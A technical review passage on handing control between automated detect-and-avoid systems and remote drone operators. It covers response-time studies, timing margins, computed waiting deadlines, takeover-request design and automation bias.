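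The 12.8-second mean for radar-only aircraft leaves out the slowest cases, so it may not be a real improvement. In the planned caution conflict with a radar-only aircraft, the two aircraft met head-on at a closing speed of at least 300 knots. At that speed, 90 seconds of warning requires 7.5 nautical miles, which was beyond the radar's range, and the caution alert lasted only 16 seconds on average. In 37 of 65 conflicts, the resolution advisory arrived before the pilot had sent any command, so the mean excludes them. In another 16, the pilot manoeuvred but still received an advisory, and in the remaining 12, the pilot manoeuvred early enough to prevent one.

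Most of the losses were slight, with an average intrusion into the well-clear volume of under 6% on NASA's severity scale. In *A human-in-the-loop evaluation of ACAS Xu*, Rorie, Smith and colleagues (2020) attribute this to the pilots' rapid responses to resolution advisories. Nine losses came after a full warning, with a caution alert about an aircraft broadcasting its position. Six of these happened because the display showed unsafe altitudes as safe. One pilot returned to course too soon and another chose an ineffective manoeuvre. Only one of the nine losses came from delay, a long wait for the controller on a congested frequency.

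Pilots responded to the first resolution advisory in an average of 2.9 seconds, and 97% of those responses met the five-second requirement. The control station filled in the new heading or altitude, so the pilot only had to click "Send". In an earlier trial without this feature, pilots took more than seven seconds to enter a turn, about four to enter a climb or descent, and nine to enter both. The researchers added the feature because the pilots could not meet the requirement without it.

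### What makes operators faster or slower

Asking for a clearance takes time, although pilots adjust to the time they have. Santiago and Mueller (2015), in *Pilot Evaluation of a UAS Detect-and-Avoid System's Effectiveness in Remaining Well Clear*, ran two simulations with 21 professional drone pilots in all. They counted only the conflicts in which the pilot stayed well clear.

| | Without a clearance | With a clearance |
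|---|---|---|
| First simulation, median response | 16 s | 27 s |
| First simulation, mean response | 20.8 s | 31.2 s |
| Second simulation, median response | 9 s | 16 s |
| Second simulation, mean response | 10.8 s | 18.7 s |

In the first simulation, pilots sent their commands at nearly the same point whether or not they had asked for a clearance, 54 seconds before closest approach with one and 52 without. Asking for a clearance therefore does not necessarily delay the manoeuvre by seven to eleven seconds. The pilots seem to have had a deadline in mind for manoeuvring and to have used any spare time before it to call the controller. Response time thus partly reflects how much time pilots believed they had, and if a designer allows ten more seconds, the operator may use some of them.

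Pilots were faster overall in the second simulation. Santiago and Mueller suggest three reasons: all of its displays put traffic on the pilot's main map, the training was better, and the shorter days may have left pilots less tired. The experiment could not separate the effects of these three changes.

The type of alert has a large effect on the pilot's response because it indicates how much time remains. Fern (2016), in *SC-228 Inclusion of DAA Warning Alert for TCAS Interoperability*, divided the response into the time before the pilot began to enter a command and the time spent entering it. In one simulation, a caution alert meant that loss of well clear was 25 to 75 seconds away, and a warning alert meant that it was less than 25 seconds away. The ranges below span the averages for four displays.

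| | Caution alert | Warning alert |
|---|---|---|
| Before starting to enter a command | 9.6–20.7 s | 3.8–4.8 s |
| Entering the command | 6.3–9.9 s | 4.2–6.1 s |
| Total | 18.3–27.0 s | 7.7–10.4 s |

Pilots saved time under a warning mostly by starting sooner. They took longest to start, an average of 20.7 seconds, with a display that had a tool for testing possible manoeuvres. They used the tool at length during caution alerts but hardly at all during warnings.

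Better controls can cut several seconds from the time it takes to enter the command. In an older simulation that Fern also analysed, pilots spent about eight seconds on entry when they had to set up the manoeuvre themselves, and two to three when the software loaded a suggestion into the controls. Response time also depends on the type of control, and pilots using a hand controller have responded in two to four seconds. A designer should measure response times on the actual control station, because a figure from another station could be wrong by more than the whole time margin.

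Pilots can also respond faster because the task is simpler and they expect it. *An Examination of Two Non-Cooperative Detect and Avoid Well Clear Definitions*, by Monk, Rorie and colleagues, reports a study in which twelve active-duty pilots flew a smaller simulated drone with a low-power radar that reached only 3.5 nautical miles. In the fastest head-on encounters, closing at 270 knots, an aircraft at that range is 47 seconds away. The study compared two smaller definitions of well clear, one of 2,200 feet and one of 2,000 feet with a 15-second time element. Pilots responded to caution alerts in an average of 12.6 seconds under the first definition and 12.3 seconds under the second, over five seconds faster than in NASA's earlier work. They stayed well clear in 99% of 184 conflicts. The only two losses of well clear involved the same pilot, who tried to avoid the traffic by changing altitude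 alone.

The pilots could act quickly because the drone climbed at only 500 feet a minute but turned at 7 degrees a second, which left them little to decide except which way to turn and how far. They also learned to expect alerts that could become urgent within seconds. Because they acted so quickly, the controller had approved only 64% and 51% of the manoeuvres in advance under the two definitions, compared with 86% in the earlier work. Pilots usually called the controller seven or eight seconds after the alert, then had to turn before the reply came.

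The pilots in the radar study called their performance "as good as it gets". They expected real responses to be slower because of long shifts, link delay and busier radio frequencies. These simulations also included little surprise. A pilot in the 2019 study met a planned conflict every seven or eight minutes, while an operator supervising a delivery route might go months without one. Fern describes a simpler test in which pilots faced short encounters in quick succession and "called" a controller who was a researcher sitting beside them. They answered warnings in seven seconds, but Fern thought they would be slower in real operations.

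### A worked case

If a large drone receives a caution alert 90 seconds before closest approach and nothing changes, a resolution advisory will follow with 30 seconds left. The operator therefore has 60 seconds to resolve the conflict before the advisory overrides their choice of manoeuvre. If all link delay takes ten seconds, the operator's response takes 17 and a 70-degree turn at 3 degrees a second takes about 23, these steps use about 50 of the 60 seconds.

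| Item | Time used | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Caution alert to resolution advisory | – | 60 s |
| Link delay, both ways | 10 s | 50 s |
| Operator's response, including air traffic control | 17 s | 33 s |
| 70-degree turn | 23 s | 10 s |

The time margin is ten seconds. If the operator takes 30 seconds instead of 17, the margin falls to minus three seconds, and the advisory arrives while the aircraft is still turning.

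This calculation assumes that the turn must finish before the advisory, which is stricter than necessary in many encounters because part of a turn may be enough to remove the conflict. If the turn only had to begin before the advisory, the margin would be 33 seconds. The calculation allows too much time, however, if the operator must preserve well clear. Two aircraft on a collision course lose well clear at least five seconds before the advisory, which leaves the operator about 55 seconds and a margin of five seconds.

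A designer who subtracts both Santiago and Mueller's response times and a separate link delay may count some seconds twice, because their second simulation already included communication delays. Ten seconds is also a cautious allowance for link delay, about 30 times the round trip that AURA measured.

Small changes to the other inputs can also use up the margin. *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems* (Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues, 2026) assumed that pilots would turn at 2 degrees a second after an early alert, but kept the 3-degree rate for resolution advisories. In a follow-on to the low-power radar study, NASA (2020) found that pilots turned an average of 99 degrees off course. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

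| Change to the worked case | Time margin |
|---|---|
| None | 10 s |
| Operator responds in 30 s | −3 s |
| Link delay is 0.3 s | 19 s |
| Aircraft turns at 2 degrees a second | −2 s |
| Aircraft turns at 7 degrees a second | 23 s |
| Aircraft must turn 99 degrees | 0 s |
| Caution alert lasts only 16 s | −34 s |

The last row matches the average alert for radar-only aircraft in the 2019 simulation. Even with no link delay, an average operator could not have completed the turn before the advisory. Pilots in the simulation could be late even when they worked quickly, and a better display would not have given them enough time.

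### Why the average response is the wrong figure

If the time allowed only just covers the mean response time, it will be too short whenever the operator is slower than average. How often that happens depends on the spread of response times, which is usually skewed because no response can take less than zero seconds but a few take very long. Stroeve and colleagues report that responses to resolution advisories in the 2019 study ranged from under one second to more than ten, even with the "Send" button already prepared.

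In Santiago and Mueller's first simulation, responses with a clearance had a median of 27 seconds, a mean of 31.2 and a standard deviation of 17.9. The gamma and lognormal distributions, two skewed curves that statisticians often use for waiting times, both fit these figures well. On either curve, one response in ten takes longer than about 54 seconds and one in twenty longer than about 65. These estimates may be too low, because the data leave out every conflict in which the pilot failed to stay well clear.

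In the worked case, the operator can take up to 27 seconds to respond. If the 2019 response times were as widely spread, relative to their mean, as those in an older simulation, about one in seven would exceed that limit, even though the average operator has ten seconds to spare. Cutting the link delay to a third of a second would reduce the share to about one in twenty. These estimates are rough because they rely on the older simulation's spread, but they show that a substantial share of responses can be too late even when the average margin is positive.

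A faster average response time can hide more late responses. Fern compared the simulation that had caution and warning alerts with an older one that had a single alert for the whole period from about 70 seconds before loss of well clear to the loss itself. Pilots with the single alert responded sooner on average, in 10 to 16 seconds. Yet slow responses caused about three-quarters of the losses of well clear for which they were responsible, compared with 13% in the simulation with two alert levels. When less than 15 seconds remained, pilots with the single alert waited for the controller's approval 47% of the time, compared with 20% for those with two levels. The displays also differed, so the alerts may not explain the whole gap.

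How long a designer should give the operator to respond depends on what happens when the response is late. If the aircraft will fly the resolution advisory itself, a late response means an abrupt manoeuvre and perhaps an annoyed air traffic controller, so allowing enough time for 95% of responses may be enough. If nothing else protects the aircraft, one failure in twenty is far too many. However long the operator is given, the aircraft needs a default action in case the operator has left the desk.

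Simulating many encounters, with each delay drawn from its own measured distribution, shows how often the operator has too little time. Adding up the slowest plausible time for every step is a mistake, because an operator who is slow to notice the alert will not always meet a busy controller and a poor link as well. The simulation should account for delays that tend to occur together, since heavy traffic, for example, can distract the operator and congest the radio frequency at the same time.

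Success rates show the same pattern as the response times. In Santiago and Mueller's first simulation, pilots lost well clear in 16 of the 18 conflicts that gave them less than about 15 seconds' warning. In the second, they stayed well clear in 93% to 96% of conflicts when they had more than 20 seconds, and in 50% to 76% when they had less. Santiago and Mueller recommend alerting the pilot at least 40 seconds before loss of well clear, and much earlier if the sensors can identify real conflicts reliably at that distance.

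### Why more time is not always better

Air traffic controllers object to manoeuvres that come too early, which limits how much time can be gained by alerting the operator sooner. Mueller, Isaacson and Stevens (2016), in *Air Traffic Controller Acceptability of Unmanned Aircraft System Detect-and-Avoid Thresholds*, asked 15 retired controllers to manage a busy simulated sector in which drone pilots requested or began manoeuvres 60, 90 or 120 seconds before closest approach. The controllers thought 120 seconds was too early, because a pilot looking out of a window would seldom worry about traffic that far away. They found 90 seconds generally acceptable unless the aircraft were more than about ten nautical miles apart. They also strongly preferred pilots to ask before manoeuvring, and one wrote that he would have reprimanded a pilot for turning without a clearance.

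Mueller and colleagues propose that drone pilots wait until the other aircraft is about 80 seconds or six nautical miles away before asking the controller for a manoeuvre, and manoeuvre immediately if it is within 60 seconds and four nautical miles. That leaves about 20 seconds for the conversation, which the low-power radar study assumes will take at least 15. The alert can come earlier, so an operator who sees the conflict at 110 seconds can spend the next 30 seconds understanding it and choosing a manoeuvre, and have the request ready when the controller is willing to hear it.

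Research on cars suggests that giving an operator too much time can also be a problem. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on drivers taking over from automation. Outcomes improved when drivers had more time than they needed, but worsened when the time budget became unnecessarily long, partly because a driver who sees no problem yet may take the request for a false alarm. A remote operator cannot look through a windscreen and has only the display to show that an early request is real. Liang et al. favour a time budget that adapts to the situation, equal to the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. An aircraft could do something similar by computing in flight how long it can safely wait.

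## Deciding in flight how long to wait for a command

A fixed deadline gives the operator the same time to answer whatever the aircraft is doing. Suppose another aircraft is seven nautical miles away and the drone needs the 23-second turn from the worked case. The drone must start turning about 58 seconds before closest approach to finish before the 35-second limit for well clear. In the earlier head-on example, with 90 seconds to closest approach, it can wait 32 seconds for a command. If the other aircraft is instead closing from behind at 60 knots, the drone can wait about six minutes. A 30-second deadline suits the head-on case but needlessly takes the decision away from the operator in the other.

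Collision avoidance software has traditionally assumed that pilots take a fixed time to respond. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that TCAS, the system airliners carry, assumes a pilot responds five seconds after an advisory. Its successor, ACAS X, treats the delay as random and allows for that when choosing an advisory. Neither system calculates how long it could wait for a person to choose a different action.

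Some fighter aircraft compute a deadline for avoiding the ground rather than other traffic. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the software compares the aircraft's path with a terrain map and takes over at the last instant, rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5g. Acting earlier would interrupt pilots who were in no danger. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a study of a different system, found that it prevented 98.5% of simulated ground collisions but would have intervened unnecessarily in over 30% of more than 8,000 recorded flights.

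### The map of waiting times

Tabassum and Bai (2021) applied a computed deadline to late commands in *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control*. They assumed a drone whose detect and avoid system can evade traffic without help. Separate software, the "allocation agent", each second either lets that system act or holds course in case the operator's command arrives.

Most of the calculation takes place before the flight. It uses a Markov decision process, a model in which the situation changes step by step, partly by chance and partly through the action chosen. Six variables describe the situation:

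- the distance to the other aircraft along the drone's direction of flight
- the distance to it sideways
- the difference in height
- the other aircraft's horizontal speed
- the difference in vertical speed
- the other aircraft's heading

The two possible actions are to wait or to evade. Evading earns a reward of zero and ends the calculation. Waiting for one second earns

R = 1 − min(1220 / HMD, 122 / d)

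where HMD is the predicted horizontal miss distance and d is the height difference, both in metres. If HMD is 610 and d is 61, both fractions equal 2 and the reward is −1, so evading is better for that second. If d is 244 instead, the smaller fraction is 0.5 and the reward is +0.5, because the height difference alone keeps the aircraft apart.

In the model, the other aircraft changes speed, turns, climbs or descends at random, with a set probability for each change. Tabassum and Bai used the model to find the better action in every situation. They then traced the possible paths from each situation to a loss of well clear and averaged the waiting times along those paths, giving more weight to the more likely ones. The waiting times in the resulting map range from 1 to 40 seconds, and most are between 5 and 10. They are shorter for head-on encounters than for overtaking ones.

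In flight, the agent looks up the mapped time for the current situation every second. It waits for a command only if that time is at least four seconds and a separate projection shows no loss of well clear within a set look-ahead time. If either test fails, the detect and avoid system takes over. The four seconds act as a reserve, so if the mapped time starts at ten seconds and falls by one each second, the aircraft waits about six seconds.

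### What happens to a late command

A command that arrives late may no longer fit the situation, so the agent checks it before the aircraft flies it:

1. If the command is still safe, the aircraft flies it as sent.
2. If not, the agent looks for a safe manoeuvre in the same plane and direction, such as a sharper left turn in place of a gentle one.
3. If there is none, it looks for a safe manoeuvre in the same plane, which may mean turning right when the operator asked for left.
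4. If that fails too, it accepts any safe manoeuvre that the detect and avoid system can offer.

Tabassum and Bai call steps 2 to 4 "blending", though the agent does not average the two commands. If the operator steers left around an obstacle and the software steers right, averaging their commands could send the aircraft straight into it.

The third step is harder to defend. An operator may have chosen left because of a storm or another aircraft on the right, and a right turn would keep the manoeuvre in the same plane but defeat its purpose. The first step also has a gap, because it doesn't check whether a safe command is still needed. If the other aircraft has already turned away, a late climb command may be safe but unnecessary.

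The published steps also contain no rule for a manoeuvre already under way. If the automation has begun a right turn and a late left-turn command passes the safety check, the aircraft reverses. ACAS X discourages such reversals by including the previous advisory in its calculation and penalising a change of direction.

### What the simulations found

Tabassum and Bai tested the agent in 10,000 simulated encounters of four minutes each. They considered communication delays between 0.2 and 10 seconds, and in the runs with varying delay used a mean of about 5 seconds and a standard deviation of 3. Three of their five configurations show the main results:

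| | No waiting, delay varies | Fixed 5 s wait, delay always 5 s | Mapped wait, delay varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot commands received | 793,529 | 924,574 | 921,993 |
| Flown as sent | 793,529 | 857,648 | 853,974 |
| Altered by blending | 0 | 66,926 | 68,019 |
| Control passed to automation for lack of a command | 87,153 | 10,229 | 10,278 |
| Share of simulated time without well clear | 0.016% | 0.019% | 0.019% |

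Across the three configurations that waited, the aircraft received an average of 15.81% more pilot commands than with no waiting, including altered commands. With the map and a varying delay, the number of commands flown exactly as sent rose by only 7.6%. The counts average about 92 commands per encounter, far more than a pilot would choose in four minutes, so they probably include the same command at many successive time steps.

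When the agent altered a command, it kept the pilot's plane of motion (horizontal or vertical) and direction 84% of the time. In the other 16% it kept only the plane, so the aircraft turned or changed height the opposite way. The agent never had to use the last step.

No encounter in any configuration, including the one without waiting, led to a near mid-air collision, so the result cannot show whether waiting raises or lowers the risk of collision. Zero events in 10,000 trials is also compatible with a true rate of up to about three in 10,000.

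The evidence on well clear is mixed. The mapped wait with a varying delay had the fewest encounters with a loss of well clear, and no waiting with a varying delay had the most. But the total time without well clear over 667 simulated hours was about 450 seconds with the map and 380 without it, so waiting seems to have produced fewer but longer losses. Most losses were slight. On a severity scale where values under 2 are momentary and those over 10 are significant, the average was below 1 in every configuration and the worst case was 3.79. About 98% of the encounters with losses involved a fast aircraft turning towards the drone.

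Tabassum and Bai classify the risk as "remote" on an FAA scale, at about 3 in 10 million per flight hour, but they calculated this figure incorrectly. They divided the share of simulated time in which the aircraft was not well clear by the total number of hours simulated, so running ten times as many encounters would make the aircraft look ten times safer. They should have divided the number of losses of well clear by the hours. Even one loss in 667 hours would then be 1.5 per thousand hours, in the scale's worst category. That rate would not be realistic either, because every simulated flight contained an encounter.

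### Weaknesses of the method

A constant five-second wait did about as well as the map, so the experiment does not show that a computed wait beats a fixed one. However, the delay in that configuration was also a constant five seconds. The experiment did not test a fixed wait with a varying delay, where a map ought to help most.

The map is also too small, extending only 1,500 metres from the drone in each horizontal direction. An aircraft flying at 155 metres a second head-on towards a drone flying at 55 would close that distance in about seven seconds. If they were on a collision course at the same height, they would lose well clear, under the 35-second definition, while still more than seven kilometres apart. To cover the full 90 seconds from a caution alert, the map would have to extend nearly 19 kilometres and would need about 160 times as many cells at the same resolution. When choosing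 a climb or descent, ACAS X keeps its table manageable by replacing the horizontal variables with a single variable, the time until horizontal separation is lost.

Even inside its range, the map can overstate the time available, because it gives the average time to a loss of well clear and some paths get there sooner. In the model, evading also always works, however late it starts, so the waiting time does not allow for the seconds that a turn or climb needs. The separate projection provides some protection, but only if it extends far enough ahead to cover the manoeuvre.

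The model makes crude assumptions about how the other aircraft moves. An aircraft manoeuvring horizontally has an 80% chance of turning in any given second, and it can speed up or slow down by 10 metres per second every second, roughly the acceleration of a falling object. Katz and colleagues describe models of aircraft encounters built from nine months of US radar tracks, which would be a better basis for the map.

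The pilots were simulated too, using the model from *A Model of Unmanned Aircraft Pilot Detect and Avoid Maneuver Decisions* (Guendel, Kuffner and Maki, 2017), which was fitted mainly to experiments with human pilots. The model's average delays are 5 seconds to notice an alert and make a plan, 11 to get a clearance and 3 to enter the command. In an urgent case the simulated pilot skips the clearance, so the average total is 8 seconds before any link delay. A wait of 5 to 10 seconds is therefore useful mainly when the operator has already sent a command or is about to. It is too short for someone who has just looked up from another task.

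The simulated pilot also chose its manoeuvres using guidance from DAIDALUS, so it never acted on information the software lacked, and it could not be confused when the aircraft did something other than what it had commanded. A real operator who commands a left turn and sees a right turn may send a correction, which will also arrive late. *Safe and Stable Teleoperation of Quadrotor UAVs under Haptic Shared Autonomy* (2024) describes one remedy for drones flown by hand, in which the controller changes unsafe commands and pushes back on the operator's control to signal the difference. An operator who gives commands by clicking "Send" would need a message instead.

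### Computing a better deadline

Research on self-driving cars offers a better definition of the deadline. *The Safety Shell* (2023) describes a car with several independent driving systems, each proposing its own path. The software calculates a "last safe intervention time", which is how long the car can stay on its present path and still avoid unreasonable risk by switching to an emergency manoeuvre. It repeats the calculation whenever new sensor data arrive, typically every 0.05 to 0.2 seconds. Until that time runs out, the car can wait for one of its driving systems to find a safe path. A drone could wait for its operator in the same way, and the deadline would allow for how quickly that drone can turn or climb.

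A computed deadline gives the longest safe wait, but it may not be worth waiting that long. The agent keeps the same four-second reserve however long the operator has been silent, even though a longer silence makes it more likely that the link has failed. Suppose the link has failed in 5% of cases, and commands otherwise arrive with the mean delay and spread used in the simulations. The chance that the link has failed is then about 10% after 5 seconds without a command, 25% after 8 seconds, and just over half after 10 seconds. An aircraft with a long safe wait could use these odds to start a gentle manoeuvre before it needs a sharp one.

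Another approach is to make late commands less harmful. *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay*, by Bahari Kordabad, Ghosh and colleagues, uses model predictive control, which plans a sequence of turns and updates it every second. If a plan calls for ten seconds of left turn followed by straight flight, but takes effect 12 seconds late, a conventional system would start the left turn then. Their system instead applies the part of the plan meant for the twelfth second and flies straight. In simulation, this reduced the weaving that delay can cause.

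With fixed delays of 1, 4 or 12 seconds, their method never lost well clear in 48 encounters, while ACAS Xu lost it in six. However, their method had two advantages in this comparison. It used information about where the other aircraft intended to go, which ACAS Xu did not have, and it was set to stay 1.8 nautical miles away, nearly three times the horizontal well-clear distance. It also worked less well when the real delay differed from the assumed one, which is the problem the Oklahoma State agent was meant to solve.

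*LAVQA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for handling the delay before a remote operator answers. When a self-driving car asks the operator whether it is safe to turn, the system predicts the risk of collision at the moment the answer will take effect. The car then rejects answers that are out of date or physically impossible, instead of looking for a substitute. In simulated right turns, collisions fell from 81% to 9% with a delay of 0.2 seconds, but only from 97% to 73% with a delay of 0.4 seconds. The operators were also simulated, and real ones take many times longer to answer, so prediction alone is unlikely to make a late command safe in fast traffic.

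### Learned and shared control

In much of the newer research, a person and a learned controller act together throughout a task, so neither has to wait for the other. *From Novice to Skilled* (2023) used only simulated data to train a drone co-pilot that helps when it is unsure of the pilot's goal and learns how to communicate with the pilot. *SAPS* (2026) combines an operator's commands with the actions of a large pretrained robot model without trying to infer what the operator wants. Both approaches suit tasks with steady human input, such as landing or handling objects, but are a poor fit for an operator who sends one command after 15 seconds of silence.

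The evidence from human studies is also thin. *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026) reviews 195 papers published from 2020 to 2024, of which only 11 concerned unmanned aircraft. Forty-one of the 195 had fewer than two participants, and the median among the larger studies was ten. Katz and colleagues warn that collision-avoidance controllers trained by deep reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, are often brittle. A learned model could still help predict how late a command will be, provided that a simpler calculation sets the last safe moment to act.

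## What the operator needs to be shown

A computed deadline is of little use if the operator spends most of the available time working out what the takeover request means. The request must therefore supply much of what a pilot on board would already have seen or felt.

### Minimum information for a control station

A handoff request adds to what the control station already displays. In *Considerations of Unmanned Aircraft System Procedures & Control Stations*, part of an FAA-sponsored project, Pankok, Bass and colleagues (2017) drew up minimum information requirements for fixed-wing aircraft over 55 pounds flying beyond visual line of sight. For each flight task, they decided the least that the automation must do and worked out what information the operator would then need. They classified each item by how readily available it must be and by who or what can change it. Experienced pilots then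 went through three storyboarded flights to look for gaps in the requirements.

These reviewers thought a ground operator could do most tasks with much the same information as an onboard pilot, as long as it arrived promptly and accurately. The main additions replace what a pilot would see through the window, including terrain, height above the ground, and obstacles when the aircraft is near the ground. The operator also needs support for failures that an onboard pilot never faces, such as a lost link. These conclusions rest on expert judgement, and Pankok and colleagues wanted simulator trials to check them. ASTM's *New Practice for UAS Ground Control System Human Factors* is a project to define minimum requirements for stations that control automated aircraft beyond the operator's sight.

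### What a takeover request should contain

The request itself needs at least seven items:

- What happened. The operator may be looking at another screen, so the request must name the aircraft and the condition that fired the trigger. "Traffic ahead" and "left engine losing oil pressure" call on different knowledge, and "operator input required" could mean either.
- What the aircraft is doing now. It may be holding course or already turning under a recovery function, and a command that suits one case may be dangerous in the other. This line also shows who is in control.
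- What the automation recommends, and why. Judging a proposed manoeuvre is usually quicker than inventing one, and the reason gives the operator something to check.
- What else is possible. An operator who knows of a storm on the right needs to see at once whether a climb would work. Options that the software has ruled out belong here too, or the operator may waste time on them.
- How much time is left. The count should run to the last moment at which an answer helps, which comes well before the collision.
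- What will happen if nobody answers. If the aircraft will simply circle, the operator can afford to think. If it will land in the nearest field, somebody may need to clear the field.
- How old the data are. When two aircraft close at 280 knots, a ten-second-old report misstates the distance between them by about 4,700 feet, more than the whole horizontal well-clear distance.

### A bad request and a better one

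Suppose the two aircraft in the earlier head-on example are a cargo drone and a light aircraft, seven nautical miles apart and 90 seconds from meeting. A bad request might read:

> CAUTION: CONFLICT DETECTED. CONFIDENCE 0.71. OPERATOR INPUT REQUIRED. ACCEPT / REJECT

The message does not identify the drone or the manoeuvre that "accept" would start. "Reject" could mean flying straight on or choosing another manoeuvre. The 0.71 could be the probability of a conflict or the probability that the manoeuvre will work. The operator has to search the traffic display for the answers without knowing how long they can safely spend looking.

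A better request would be:

An alert for the operator of CARGO 12 might show that there is traffic ahead and that the operator has 30 seconds to answer. It would then show the recommended action, a 70° right turn to pass at least 2 miles clear, with a SEND button to order it. Below that, it would show that a light aircraft is approaching head-on at the same height, 7 miles away, and that the autopilot is holding course at 6,000 ft. It would also list the other option, a climb to 7,000 ft, which the operator has 26 seconds to choose, and show that high ground rules out a left turn. If the operator doesn't answer, the aircraft will hold course, then avoid the traffic automatically 30 seconds before closest approach. The alert would also show that the traffic position is 1 second old and comes from the other aircraft's own broadcast.

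As calculated earlier, the drone can wait 32 seconds before it must start the turn. The link takes up two of those seconds, which leaves the operator 30. A countdown to closest approach would be misleading because it would start at 90 seconds, three times as long as the operator has. The climb must start earlier than the turn because gaining 450 feet at 1,000 feet a minute takes 27 seconds, four more than the turn takes.

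Even this request has about 75 words, which take nearly 20 seconds to read at four words a second. The first three lines therefore contain what the operator needs to act, and take about seven seconds to read. The station can show most of the rest on the map. During a resolution advisory, the operator has time to read only the command. An engine fault on a twin-engined cargo aircraft may leave ten minutes, so most of the space should go to the alternatives, such as the airfields still within reach.

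### Showing the operator where to go

Standards for traffic displays distinguish suggestive guidance, which gives the pilot a range of options, from directive guidance, which gives a single manoeuvre. *An Investigation of Minimum Information Requirements for an Unmanned Aircraft System* (Williams, Caddigan and Zingale, 2017) tested three additions to a baseline display. The baseline showed each aircraft's identity, position, relative altitude, heading, climb or descent, threat level and projected path. Thirty-two pilots, half of them with drone experience, flew eight simulated encounters with each display.

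| Display | Mean losses of well clear in eight encounters |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.59 |
| Baseline plus the closest point of approach | 2.39 |
| Baseline plus bands marking headings and altitudes to avoid | 1.97 |
| Baseline plus coloured areas of the map to avoid | 1.59 |

Bands and avoidance areas both reduced the losses. Marking the closest point of approach made no significant difference, perhaps because it shows where the conflict will occur but not how to avoid it. Williams and colleagues suggest that avoidance areas worked best because they also show how urgent the manoeuvre is.

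Those pilots knew that every encounter would need a manoeuvre. To make the alerts less expected, *Minimum Information Requirements for an Unmanned Aircraft System Detect-and-Avoid Traffic Display* (Williams, 2019) had 32 pilots of crewed aircraft find and photograph hot spots during a 45-minute simulated firefighting flight. Five aircraft came near, but only two required the pilot to manoeuvre. Half of the pilots had bands and avoidance areas, and the other half had a text box for alerts directly in front of them. Williams switched off the alert sound for one of each pilot's two conflicts without telling them beforehand.

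| Mean time from alert to manoeuvre | Sound on | Sound off |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance, no alert box | 21.5 s | 57.6 s |
| No guidance, alert box | 22.2 s | 33.2 s |
| Guidance, no alert box | 17.8 s | 46.5 s |
| Guidance, alert box | 22.4 s | 22.4 s |

Guidance cut the average response time from 33.6 seconds to 27.3, but most of that gain came from the silent alerts. With the sound on, guidance saved less than two seconds. A large coloured area is probably easier to notice than a small icon changing colour, so part of the benefit may have been better detection rather than faster decisions. Guidance also halved the losses of well clear, from 20 in 32 encounters to ten. With the sound on, as it ordinarily would be, losses fell from six in 16 encounters to three in 16, but these are too few to conclude much from.

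An operator who is shown a conflict may still be unable to resolve it. Janisch (2026), in *Human Interactions with Uncrewed Air Traffic Management*, gave tower controllers a display that highlighted future conflicts between drones and crewed aircraft. The display helped controllers detect conflicts, but they could not always resolve them, and several losses of separation followed. Controllers who redirected drones one by one had the most trouble.

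An advised route goes further than bands by giving the operator a complete solution. In a March 2026 study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, Stroeve and colleagues showed nine professional remote pilots videos of two drones on crossing courses. One display used the avoidance bands of ACAS Xu. The other showed an advised route around the conflict and how far apart the drones would pass. Eight of the nine pilots preferred the route, and the ninth had no preference.

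The pilots usually understood how the software had produced the bands or the route, but many could not see how the bands would get the drone safely past the other one. In the videos, a simulated pilot following the bands turned left to the nearest edge, turned back when the band receded, then had to turn away again. In one scenario, the drone ended up flying alongside the other without passing it. With the route, the drone instead turned right early and passed 1.3 nautical miles behind the other.

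This evidence reflects the pilots' opinions rather than their performance, since they never flew either system. The bands also handled both scenarios poorly. Some pilots said they would have turned right, through the band, so they were partly judging the simulated pilot's choices. When asked to pick out the correct picture of the two tracks, they succeeded 78% of the time with bands and 81% with the route, not a significant difference. The route system also relies on aircraft sharing their intended routes, which many light aircraft could not do.

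Still, the pilots' comments are useful for designing a request. Several wanted to see the time to closest approach, even when they were shown the route, and some found the route display crowded. One suggested laying the route over the bands, which seems the best compromise. The operator would get one specific route and could still see the alternatives if it was unsuitable.

### Accepting a recommendation without checking it

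A "Send" button with the manoeuvre already filled in saves seconds, but it also makes a wrong manoeuvre faster to send. In the 2019 ACAS Xu simulation, six losses of well clear happened because the display showed unsafe altitudes as safe. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies in aviation and monitoring have found that it leads people to miss problems the system fails to flag and to act on its wrong advice.

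*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help people check alerts about cyberattacks on drones. Each of the 57 participants judged 20 alerts, first alone and then with help from a detection system that was right about 14 and wrong about six. One group saw only the system's verdict, another could explore the reasons for it on a dashboard, and a third could ask a chatbot about them.

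| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Final answer correct | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Dropped a wrong first answer when the system was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a correct first answer when the system was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Explanations raised accuracy, but the chatbot group scored barely above the 70% that a participant would have reached by accepting every verdict. Most of the improvement seems to have come from agreeing more often with a system that was usually right, and people became much worse at catching its errors. Trust ratings were almost the same for the dashboard and the chatbot (4.20 and 4.23), so a questionnaire would not have revealed the problem. This is another reason to be cautious about the higher trust that the nine remote pilots placed in the proposed route.

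The experiment differed considerably from a live handoff. Nguyen and colleagues recruited people for their experience with AI, not flying, and had them audit past incidents. They also made the system's stated confidence an unreliable sign of whether it was right, so that participants could not simply follow it. A pilot with good traffic data and a familiar display might do better, but would have less chance to check if given only 30 seconds to answer.

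How easily the operator can check the recommendation seems to be what matters. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations increased over-reliance in some cases, but reduced it when checking the advice was easy compared with solving the problem alone. In a traffic conflict, the recommendation is easy to check if a line on the map shows the proposed turn, the other aircraft's path and the distance between the two aircraft when they pass. The operator can compare that with the terrain and weather in a few seconds. A fluent paragraph about why the software recommended a right turn gives the operator more to read and little to check it against.

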